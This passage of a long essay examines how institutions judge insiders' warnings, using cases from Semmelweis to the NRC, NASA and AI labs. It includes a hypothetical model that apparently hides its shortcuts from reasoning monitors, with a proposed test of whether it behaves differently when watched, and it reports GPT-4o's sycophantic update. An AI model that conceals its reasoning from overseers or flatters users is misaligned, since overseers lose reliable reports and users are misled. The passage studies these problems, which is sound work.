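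The objection was reasonable, and the figures partly support it. The death rate had already dropped to 4.9 per cent before anyone washed in chlorine. Deaths in the midwives' clinic also fell, from 3 or 4 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If whatever helped the midwives' clinic had cut deaths in the doctors' clinic by the same proportion, the rate there would have fallen from 11.3 per cent to about 4 or 5. Washing would still have to account for a large further fall.

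Semmelweis had an explanation for the early drop in deaths. Between November 1846 and March 1847 another assistant, Breit, took his place, and Breit and his students rarely did autopsies. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis returned, so he had probably been infecting patients himself. Stang and colleagues compare this to stopping a suspect drug and then restarting it to see whether the side effect comes back.

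Hidden deaths are also an unlikely explanation for the fall in mortality. Before 1847 the doctors' clinic sometimes sent its sickest patients to other wards, where their deaths did not count towards its total, so the early figures are probably too low. Stang and colleagues calculated that transfers would have had to hide about 360 deaths in 1848 to conceal a continuing epidemic, when the clinic recorded 45 deaths that year.

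Semmelweis was right that hands carried the disease, but he wrongly blamed decaying animal matter. The main cause was a bacterium, *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which Louis Pasteur grew from a patient's blood some thirty years later. Semmelweis also insisted that decaying matter caused every case, a much broader claim than his figures could support.

Semmelweis improved the washing rule without knowing about bacteria. At first he required hand washing with chlorine only on entering the ward, because he believed the danger came from the autopsy room. In October 1847 a woman with an infected cancer of the womb lay in the bed where the rounds began, and 11 of the 12 women examined after her fell ill. Semmelweis then made everyone disinfect their hands before each examination. Even some of his allies may have valued the results more than the theory. Carter, in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and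 the rise of germ theory*, finds no evidence that Joseph Skoda, who lectured on the discovery to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in 1849, ever accepted Semmelweis's account of the disease's cause.

Semmelweis lectured on his work in 1850 but did not publish his full account until 1861, and historians have often blamed the delay for the misunderstandings. Early reports by other people were also flawed. In December 1847 the physician Ferdinand von Hebra announced that handwashing had cut the death rate from 18 per cent to 2.45 per cent. The higher figure came from April and May alone. From January to March that year, without chlorine, the rate had been between 1 and 4 per cent. The lower figure was an average that hid the autumn outbreaks. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* blames this early publicity for the misunderstandings. Semmelweis could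 have answered both complaints in 1849 by publishing every month's figures for both clinics and leaving the theory for later.

Retellings also tend to exaggerate how isolated Semmelweis was. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice from January 1852, called his evidence "overwhelming". *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* attributes his failure to a fight over academic freedom at the medical school, which turned Klein against him, and rejects as a myth some modern writers' view that his difficult personality was to blame. Klein may therefore have had a bad motive as well as a fair objection, but the way to deal with the objection was still to test it.

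### Wegener's evidence and his missing mechanism

The Vienna doctors could have started washing their hands with little trouble while they argued about causes. Geologists didn't have to decide whether to act on continental drift, so their long refusal to believe in it is easier to forgive.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, assembled evidence from several fields. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and old mountain belts that stop at one coast seem to resume on the other. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile that could hardly have crossed an ocean, have been found only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient glaciers left marks in India, Australia, South Africa and South America, which is easier to understand if those lands were once joined near the South Pole.

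Most of Wegener's opponents accepted the fossil evidence and explained it by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. But continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor and should not sink into it. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on poor measurements that put Greenland's westward drift at more than ten metres a year, hundreds of times too fast.

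In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the lack of a mechanism can't be the whole reason geologists rejected drift. They had accepted other things they could not explain, including the ice ages. By about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had also suggested a plausible mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but most American geologists still did not accept drift. Oreskes thinks drift conflicted with their ideas about how to do geology, which is a source of resistance on Barber's list.

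New measurements changed their minds. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as they form, and in the 1950s physicists used them to trace the magnetic pole's apparent past positions. Rocks from Europe and North America gave different paths, but the paths lined up if the continents had once been joined. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards on both sides. Because the Earth's field reverses from time to time, each side of a ridge should carry a matching set of magnetic stripes. The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected his paper.

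By 1966 surveys of the Pacific floor had found almost perfectly symmetrical magnetic stripes, and their spacing matched the dates of field reversals that others had worked out from lava on land. Geologists had wanted a mechanism from Wegener, but this precise, confirmed prediction persuaded most of them within a few years, even though they still disagreed about what drives the continents' movement.

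### Marshall, Warren and the trials on ulcers

In a more recent case, the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a broth of bacteria that he believed caused stomach ulcers. The drink did not prove that they do, and his colleagues had some good reasons to hesitate. *Complement proteins in unexpected places* gives the popular, mostly true version, in which Marshall had to drink the broth to prove his claim because his colleagues would not believe him, and he eventually won a Nobel Prize.

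In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples at the Royal Perth Hospital. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria and that excess acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall joined Warren in 1981, and they examined 100 patients. They found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers (ulcers just below the stomach) and in most of those with stomach ulcers.

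Anyone with a suitable stain and a microscope could confirm that the bacteria were there, and within a few years doctors in several countries had done so. It was still unclear whether the bacteria caused ulcers, because they might have been growing in tissue that was already damaged. Many people who carried them had no ulcer, and we now know that most carriers never develop one.

Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium in 1984. He became ill with an inflamed stomach and recovered without getting an ulcer. This was good evidence that it can cause inflammation in a healthy stomach, at least in one person. To show that the bacterium causes ulcers, doctors had to kill it and see whether the ulcers stopped coming back.

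Marshall, Warren and their colleagues reported such a trial in 1988. Ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of the patients who still had the bacterium and in 21 per cent of those who no longer had it. The difference was striking, but patients whose treatment had worked might have differed in other ways from those whose treatment had failed. Some had also received bismuth, which may itself help ulcers heal.

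A trial in Vienna, published by Enno Hentschel and colleagues in 1993, removed both doubts. They gave about a hundred patients with recurring duodenal ulcers the standard acid-reducing drug plus either antibiotics or a placebo, assigned at random. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 8 per cent of the patients given antibiotics and 86 per cent of those given the placebo. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

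The doctor Kimball Atwood argued in the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that the story that Marshall's work was suppressed is largely a myth. An Australian medical society did turn down his proposed conference talk in 1983, but *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters from him and Warren that year and their full study in 1984. Other researchers quickly took up the idea. It then took roughly a decade to find a treatment that reliably killed the bacterium and to follow patients for long enough.

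Atwood's argument is persuasive about the researchers, who treated the claim as unproven and tested it, as they should have. But many patients treated only with acid-reducing drugs in those years had their ulcers return, and doctors might have run a large trial sooner if more of them had thought it worthwhile.

### Recording the observation before judging the explanation

These cases suggest that a lab should record whether an observation is real before judging the explanation for it. Someone writes down what the employee saw and how many times they saw it in how many attempts, and a colleague tries to reproduce it. The employee's theory goes in a separate part of the record. The OPERA team did almost exactly this, so their mistake embarrassed them somewhat but did not commit them to a false theory of physics.

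The rule has limits. Some observations take too much work to check, and Rayleigh's critics were probably right not to spend months on his. A lab will seldom have that excuse when it only needs to do a rerun. Some observations also depend on a theory or on delicate instruments, as Wegener's figures for Greenland did, so a colleague needs to check how someone made a measurement as well as the result.

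People can also trust an explanation too much because the observation behind it has been confirmed. In 1852 the British statistician William Farr showed that death rates in London's recent cholera epidemic had fallen steadily with elevation above the Thames. The pattern was real, but Farr took it as support for the usual theory that foul air spread the disease. In fact, people in low-lying districts tended to drink dirtier water. The physician John Snow argued that water was to blame, and *The puzzle of scientific progress* lists the resistance he met alongside Wegener's. The mistake mattered because officials who feared bad smells had been flushing cesspools into the Thames, and many Londoners drank from it.

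A lab can therefore act on a confirmed observation alone if the action makes sense under every explanation that is still plausible. Handwashing met this condition because it took little effort and would help whether the hands carried decaying matter or something else. Flushing the cesspools would help only if the foul-air theory was true. The engineer's lab could add a second kind of monitor before anyone knows why the model omits its shortcuts, but it would have to learn the cause before retraining the model to be honest.

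### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI weighed its testers' impressions of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, against favourable measurements, and made what it later called "the wrong call". It began releasing the update on April 24. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27 the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

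OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, so the cause was less certain than the behaviour.

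The company had several kinds of evidence before the launch.

| Check | Result | Why it could miss sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on prepared questions | Generally good | None of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Trials with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | People may like a model that agrees with them |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

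The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the launch process did not yet include their work.

The company then had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well.

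The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval. If a sycophantic model is as likely as a good one to please people in a short trial, a successful trial does not change the odds that the model is sycophantic. Suppose, for illustration, that expert testers say something feels off about 15 per cent of harmless updates and 60 per cent of seriously flawed ones. Their unease is evidence as strong as the single reviewer's approval in the earlier example, and it raises a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw to 17 per cent, whatever the users thought.

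Under the working rule, OpenAI would have investigated what the testers were noticing. The testers could have saved the answers that bothered them, and other staff could have compared those with the old model's answers to the same questions without knowing which model wrote each one. If the new model had praised bad plans more often, OpenAI would have had a count to support the testers' vague impression within a day or two. The update could probably have waited that long, since it was to a model already in use.

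The testers' remark looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not said how often testers were uneasy about the ones that caused no trouble. People who know a product well may dislike almost any change to its style. A company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would lose many good ones, so testers' unease is a better reason to run a test than to cancel a launch.

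OpenAI promised to go further. In its May 2025 account, it committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. The promise leaves open how many testers have to be uneasy, who decides whether their concern blocks the launch, and what evidence would lift the block.

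OpenAI has since started measuring sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with that model in August 2025, gave the main version a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for a recent GPT-4o (lower is better). The tests would now be more likely to catch a repeat of the April problem. But the company can score only the faults it has already thought of, and the April testers had noticed one that it was not yet measuring.

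A tester who notices another fault like sycophancy would have to rely mainly on the 2025 promise, because the fault might also fall outside the severe risks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The tester could also file a safety concern under the Raising Concerns Policy, but that policy does not require anyone to hold the launch during the review.

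## Who judges the concern

A lab that receives a warning has to choose who judges it, and the people who know most about a model are usually the ones who want to release it. The engineer's 14 transcripts would probably go first to the team that trained the model. Its members could quickly tell whether a missing step is a quirk of the software, but they have spent months preparing the release, and some have already told their managers that the model is ready. A reviewer from another part of the company has less reason to dismiss her concern, but may need a week of the ten days left before the release to learn how the logs work.

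In signal detection terms, a stake in the release shifts a judge's threshold, while ignorance of the system makes a judge worse at telling valid concerns from mistaken ones. Suppose a member of the release team would pass 90 per cent of valid concerns and 10 per cent of mistaken ones if neutral, but is so keen to launch that they pass only 1 per cent of the mistaken ones. With the same bell curves as before, they would then pass only about 59 per cent of the valid ones. An outsider with no stake and little knowledge might pass 70 per cent of valid concerns and 30 per cent of mistaken ones. Given 10 valid concerns and 190 mistaken ones, the team member would pass about 6 valid and 2 mistaken, and the outsider 7 valid and 57 mistaken.

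A lab could reduce both problems by having insiders explain the evidence and someone without a stake decide what to do about it. Institutions often have an independent expert study the evidence instead, and then let the head of the criticized department decide whether to accept the findings.

### Vioxx and the office that had approved it

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a large trial published the next year, patients taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen had protected the patients taking it. In 2002 the FDA added the finding to Vioxx's label and left the drug on sale.

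David Graham, a doctor in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, then led a study of the medical records of 1.39 million patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente. Of these, 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 a rival drug, Celebrex. High doses of Vioxx tripled the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*.

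In August 2004 Graham was about to present the results at a conference and conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose of Vioxx. He later told the Senate Finance Committee that his managers pressed him to change that conclusion (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The head of the office that reviews new drugs suggested changing it because the FDA was not considering a warning against high doses. At a meeting in September, a manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx because its own trial had found that long-term users had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people taking a placebo.

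This is Graham's account. Kweder (2004) defended the FDA's drug reviews at the same hearing in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*. The managers could have raised the fair scientific objection that doctors may have given Vioxx to patients who were already more likely to have heart attacks. They could also have let Graham publish the tripled risk and disputed only his advice about prescribing. But if Graham described the email correctly, its writer started from what the agency planned to do and worked back to what the study should conclude.

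After Graham went to the Senate, FDA managers tried to discredit him by making anonymous calls to a group that protects whistleblowers, according to a Washington Post report relayed in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

Graham blamed how the FDA divided the work. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and to act, it had to admit that its approval had been a mistake or had become one. The Office of Drug Safety could only advise. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval.

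Sharing the decision seems wiser than giving it to the safety office alone, because safety staff have a stake as well. People blame them for a harmful drug they failed to stop but seldom for a useful one they delayed. Graham was also right about Vioxx but not about everything. At the hearing he named five other drugs whose safety he thought needed another look. Two of them, Bextra and Meridia, later left the American market over safety concerns, but the cholesterol drug Crestor is still one of the most widely prescribed medicines in the country.

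### The nuclear regulator's differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has one of the most detailed procedures for judging its own staff's objections. Employees can file a "non-concurrence" to object to a draft before the agency decides, or a "differing professional opinion" to object to a position it has already taken.

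The rules that NRC (2023) published for these opinions have these stages:

| Stage | Who is responsible | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme manager and the head of the enforcement office | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | The programme manager, the employee and the official who will decide | 10 |
| Choice of panel | The same people and the head of the enforcement office | 10 |
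| Panel's report | Normally three experts | 75 |
| Written decision | Normally the director of the office or region that took the disputed position | 30 |
| Appeal, if the employee files one within 15 days | The agency's executive director or, for some offices, the commissioners | 77 |

The employee starts by filling in a form, though she should normally have talked to her managers first. On the form, she describes the position she disputes, her own view, what could happen if the agency does not adopt it, and how urgent, serious and complex she thinks the matter is. If she wants to hide her name, a manager can file for her, but the agency sends completely anonymous reports elsewhere.

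The employee may list people she would like on the panel, and the panel should normally include one of them. The chair usually comes from another office and can't be her immediate boss or her boss's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it, which stops the panel from answering an easier question than the one she asked. Its members are not supposed to consider her qualifications or motives.

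The panel reports to an office director or regional administrator, who makes the decision. This official can reject the panel's report but must explain the decision in writing, and normally runs the office whose position the employee is challenging. The NRC therefore provides for an independent study of the evidence but leaves the decision to an interested party, as the FDA did.

The appeal partly corrects this because it goes to someone above that office. But the person hearing the appeal doesn't have to set up a new panel, and contractors can't appeal at all. When the process ends, the employee can ask the agency to publish the case file. The official who made the original decision has the final say over which parts to release, although anyone can request the file under freedom of information law.

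An employee who used every stage could wait about ten months. In March 2026 the NRC cut the target for an opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on how much the issue matters for safety. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that reviewers will now work on nothing else until they finish, and that the agency will first check whether it has already answered the same objection. Two trials of the faster method, both with non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 business days, roughly the time the engineer has before her model's release. Two trials are too few to tell whether reviewers can find a subtle error that quickly.

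### What the opinions changed, and what happened to the people who filed them

Staff seldom use the procedure. The agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, but NRC (2014) counted only 28 opinions in the ten years since 2004. The agency had decided 24 of these, and an employee had withdrawn one. The count does not show how many of the 24 decisions changed the agency's position. An earlier NRC assessment covered nine opinions, two of which had closed by the end of 2005 and led to improvements.

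Panels sided with the employee in some cases and with management in others. One employee objected when the agency closed a safety finding against the Columbia nuclear plant in Washington state, and gave 24 reasons. The panel upheld 20 of them and recommended that the agency reopen the finding or explain why it had closed it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. Another employee objected when the agency let the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run with one emergency generator out of action. The same organisation's *NRC’s Decision Making* says that managers chose three members of the panel and took one from the employee's list, and that most of the panel sided with management. The majority may have done so because management was right. The organisation campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation and may have picked cases that put the agency in a bad light.

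In 2014, the agency surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said the panel was knowledgeable and impartial, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. Six had received an award. But the survey missed anyone who had left because of how colleagues treated them.

A survey that same year of staff who had filed formal objections, apparently through the non-concurrence process, gave a much worse impression. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) says three-quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities and a quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views.

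Such reports are hard to check. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings in the period right after a non-concurrence, but could not show that the objection was the cause. The agency's own study of reprisal, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), apparently found only five formal reports in three years. It suggested that staff might not report reprisal because they feared disbelief or more retaliation, and concluded that the data did not prove reprisal was widespread.

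Lochbaum (2018) disagreed in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The agency defines a chilling effect as a perception that dissent will lead to reprisal, so he thought the surveys were enough to establish one. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, also obtained an uncensored page about people who had filed differing professional opinions. Every respondent to a 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, but he acknowledged that there may have been only one respondent.

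The agency-wide surveys are more reliable because thousands of people could answer. The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015. Although the NRC had a careful way of judging objections, some of its experts still kept theirs to themselves. In 2015, about 15 per cent of staff said they would not use either formal procedure, and four-fifths of those gave fear of the consequences as the reason.

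### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA focuses more on moving a disagreement upwards quickly than on finding an independent judge. Under its project rules, a team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can keep appealing as far as the head of NASA. When time is short, the two sides can present the case orally and do the paperwork later.

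Since Columbia, NASA has also kept a separate chain of engineering and safety officials, called the technical authorities, who do not answer to project managers. A dissenting engineer can therefore find an ally who doesn't depend on the project's schedule. But the higher someone is in either chain, the more likely they are to worry about NASA's promises to Congress and the public.

The joint document would suit the engineer's lab. She and the release team could probably agree within a day that the model took 14 shortcuts without mentioning them, leaving the executive to settle only what that means. The NRC's panel would examine that dispute more thoroughly, but under its old timetable the model would have been on sale for months by the time it finished.

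In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) compared the NRC's procedures with those at NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration, the FDA's drug centre and the drug company Pfizer. NASA offers an anonymous option and has an ombudsman, an official who helps people settle disputes. At the FDA, a manager who decides against a recommendation must explain why in a memo. None of the three government agencies measured how well its procedure worked except through staff surveys, which could show whether dissenters felt heard but not how often the decisions were right.

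### Charles Camarda and the Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 NASA sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon on the Artemis I mission. It returned with charred material missing from its heat shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The next capsule, which was to carry four astronauts, already had the same kind of shield. NASA kept the shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere. The programme's manager, Howard Hu, expected the shield to lose some char, but less than on Artemis I, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

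Charles Camarda, a heat shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, thought NASA did not understand the problem well enough to fly a crew. He had retired, so he argued in public instead of filing a formal dissent. Among other things, he complained that a computer tool for predicting cracks was not based on physics and relied on values for the material's permeability to gas that varied by a factor of 1,000. He also said some of the people involved had misjudged the foam damage to Columbia with a similar tool. If so, that was a good reason to find a fresh reviewer but weak evidence that they were wrong this time.

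NASA's chief, Jared Isaacman, invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to meet the agency's heat shield experts in January 2026. Isaacman said at the start that he had accepted the decision to fly and hoped the meeting would ease some of the two men's concerns, according to *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* on the blog Behind the Black. Olivas, who had served on an independent team that reviewed the damage, thought the engineers had done their job. Camarda still called the plan "crazy" in a report that AccuWeather carried.

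Isaacman gave Camarda, a critic from outside the agency, more attention than most organisations would, and NASA had already had its findings reviewed. Behind the Black noted that the engineers also had data suggesting the capsule's hull would survive even if the shield failed completely. But the decision had been made before the meeting began, so the meeting could only explain it. To judge Camarda's objection, Isaacman would have needed to have someone from neither side check the crack predictions, and to be willing to postpone the flight if they turned out badly.

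The astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 and landed safely. Their safe return is only weak evidence against Camarda's warning that the risk was too high. Scientific American quoted another critic who expected the flight to succeed, yet put the chance of heat shield failure at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50.

Suppose someone thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 1 in 5 or 1 in 1,000. A safe flight has an 80 per cent chance of happening under the first view and a 99.9 per cent chance under the second, so by Bayes' rule the first view still has a 44 per cent probability after one safe flight. If the pessimistic figure is 1 in 50 instead, its probability falls only from 50 to 49.5 per cent. It would take about 10 safe flights to cut the odds of the 1 in 5 view to a tenth of their starting value, and about 120 for the 1 in 50 view. NASA will not get that many comparable flights,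 because it has changed how it makes the shields for later missions.

The recovered shield is better evidence than the landing because engineers can measure how much char it lost and where, and compare that with what NASA's model and its critics predicted. A lab can use its logs in a similar way. If the engineer says there is a 5 per cent chance that the model will cause serious harm in its first month, a month without such harm is only weak evidence against her estimate, but the logs may show whether the model kept omitting its shortcuts.

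### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

An organisation with no dissenters, or with dissenters it finds tiresome, can appoint someone to argue against the majority. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested how well this works in experiments, published in 2001, in which small groups discussed a problem. In some groups one person sincerely disagreed with the rest, while in others an appointed devil's advocate argued the same position.

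The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. One experiment used three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one who really held the assigned view, and one who really disagreed with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. In another experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had considered the other side. Nemeth also suggests that people take an opponent more seriously when that person is visibly taking a risk.

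The experiments measured people's ideas, not whether a group reached the right answer about something dangerous, and the volunteers had little at stake. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of other experiments concluded that appointing a devil's advocate led to better decisions than simply following an expert's plan. An appointed critic is also hard to punish for criticizing, because it is their assigned job.

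The results give the engineer's lab a reason to let her make her own case to the people who decide. If she is too junior or too nervous to do this, a colleague who agrees with her would probably be more convincing than one assigned by a manager to argue her side. The NRC does something similar by letting the person who submits a concern nominate a panel member.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

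OpenAI judges severe risks at three levels. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership, which appoints the group's members, decides whether to accept it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both, and since 2024 it has had the power to delay a release until the company deals with a safety concern.

The advisory group knows enough to understand the engineer's transcripts. Its members work at the company and can question the people who trained the model or ask for another test. But as at the NRC, the experts only make recommendations, and whoever decides has a stake in the outcome. Here the executives who receive the advice answer for revenue and launch dates, and the group's members depend on them for their jobs.

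The board committee is further from the release and has the power to stop it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so the committee has technical expertise, but because it is part-time, it lacks detailed knowledge of this model. It sees mainly what the company's staff choose to show it, and its members are unlikely to ask for 14 transcripts that nobody has mentioned. The committee would judge the engineer's concern much better if the advisory group had to send it every unresolved objection in the objector's own words.

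### METR at Anthropic and the embedded assessors at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors a longer-term place inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings.

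| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Depends on the agreed work |
| Scope | Broad, like that of an examiner stationed in a bank | Agreed separately with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to wait |

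METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger. People with broad access can follow an odd result from one team to another, which matters when the evidence for a warning is spread across teams. An assessor limited to an agreed scope might be studying deception in one model while the important evidence is in another model's security logs. But OpenAI has four organisations with different methods, and they are less likely to all miss the same problem than six colleagues from one organisation. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but they have less access and fewer rights to publish.

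Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound somewhat more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records. METR is inside Anthropic because the company invited it, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

The terms on redaction will matter most in a dispute. A lab has good reasons to remove trade secrets or instructions for building a weapon, but it can call almost anything in an unreleased model's files confidential, including the transcripts readers would need to judge a warning. If an assessor can at least say publicly that the lab removed something important to the conclusion, readers know to be careful. Letting a lab delay a report is less serious than letting it veto one, although a report published after the model's release can no longer affect that release.

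Even good assessors can judge only the evidence they have the time and access to examine. METR and Redwood Research had only six days for their inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and were reportedly limited to one week's data.

The engineer also needs permission to talk to an assessor, and the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dealings with METR shows how risky such contact can be when the rules are unclear. A lab could let any employee send a safety concern, with the evidence, directly to the assessors who already have permission to see it. These assessors would know enough about the model to understand her transcripts and would have little to lose if the release were late. The lab would still make the decision, but it would know that someone outside had read the same evidence.

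## Tests that can settle the disagreement

People with no stake in a release can still disagree about the same 14 transcripts, and the lab then needs new evidence. A test that would probably come out the same way whoever is right has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it does little to settle the disagreement, however expensive it is. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had this weakness. The Vienna ulcer trial was more informative because the two sides expected very different relapse rates.

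The engineer thinks the model hides its shortcuts from the monitors, while her colleagues think it merely leaves out steps. More such transcripts won't help, since both sides expect to find omissions in them. The lab could instead give the model the same tasks under two sets of instructions. One would say that a monitor reads its reasoning and penalises shortcuts, and the other would say that nobody reads it. If the model leaves far more of its shortcuts out of its reasoning when it expects a monitor, the engineer is probably right. Equal rates would be weaker evidence against her, because the model may have learned the habit so thoroughly in training that instructions make no difference.

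Before anyone runs the test, both sides should write down what result would change their minds. The engineer might agree to stop saying "hides" if the two rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, and her colleagues might accept the word if the gap is over 20. They also need to decide how to interpret a gap of 12. Without such an agreement, people tend to search the results until they find something that supports their view. If someone checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent.

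The person who grades the transcripts shouldn't know which instructions the model received or which side each result would support. Someone else therefore has to remove the instructions first, along with anything the model says that reveals them.

### Blondlot's N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. The main sign of them was that a faint spark or glowing screen became very slightly brighter, which observers had to judge by eye in a dark room. Several other laboratories soon reported seeing the rays too. According to Skeptic magazine, most of these laboratories were in France, and national pride may have played a part because a German had discovered X-rays.

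The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot told him that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, but Wood could not see any spectrum. In the dark, Wood removed the prism without telling him and asked for the measurement again. Blondlot reported the same pattern, as APS's *September 1904* recounts. After several similar demonstrations, Wood wrote to the journal *Nature* that the rays did not exist.

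Blondlot had not agreed to this test, but his own theory implied that there would be no spectrum without a prism. The agreement between the French laboratories was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because their observers all knew what they were supposed to see and so could all make the same mistake.

Blondlot also had photographs of the effect, but they were open to the same problem. In his letter, parts of which appear in Kook Science's *N ray*, Wood pointed out that the person moving the photographic plate knew which side was supposed to receive the rays, and might have unintentionally held it there a fraction of a second longer. Wood suggested repeating the photographs jointly with Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer, two German physicists who had failed to reproduce them. When a French journal later proposed a blind test with sealed boxes, Blondlot declined, saying that the phenomena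 were too delicate for it.

A manager who played Wood's trick on an employee would probably get fewer reports afterwards. An open version of the test works just as well. Both sides agree that a third person will toss a coin before each trial to decide whether the prism stays in, and the observer then says whether the prism is there. An observer who is guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten trials right.

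### OPERA's clock

The OPERA physicists, whose neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, were also wrong, but they had been looking for the mistake from the start. By September 2011 they had timed more than 15,000 neutrinos and ruled out every fault they could think of. A majority then voted to make the result public. About 10 senior members out of some 170 people declined to sign the paper, according to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011).

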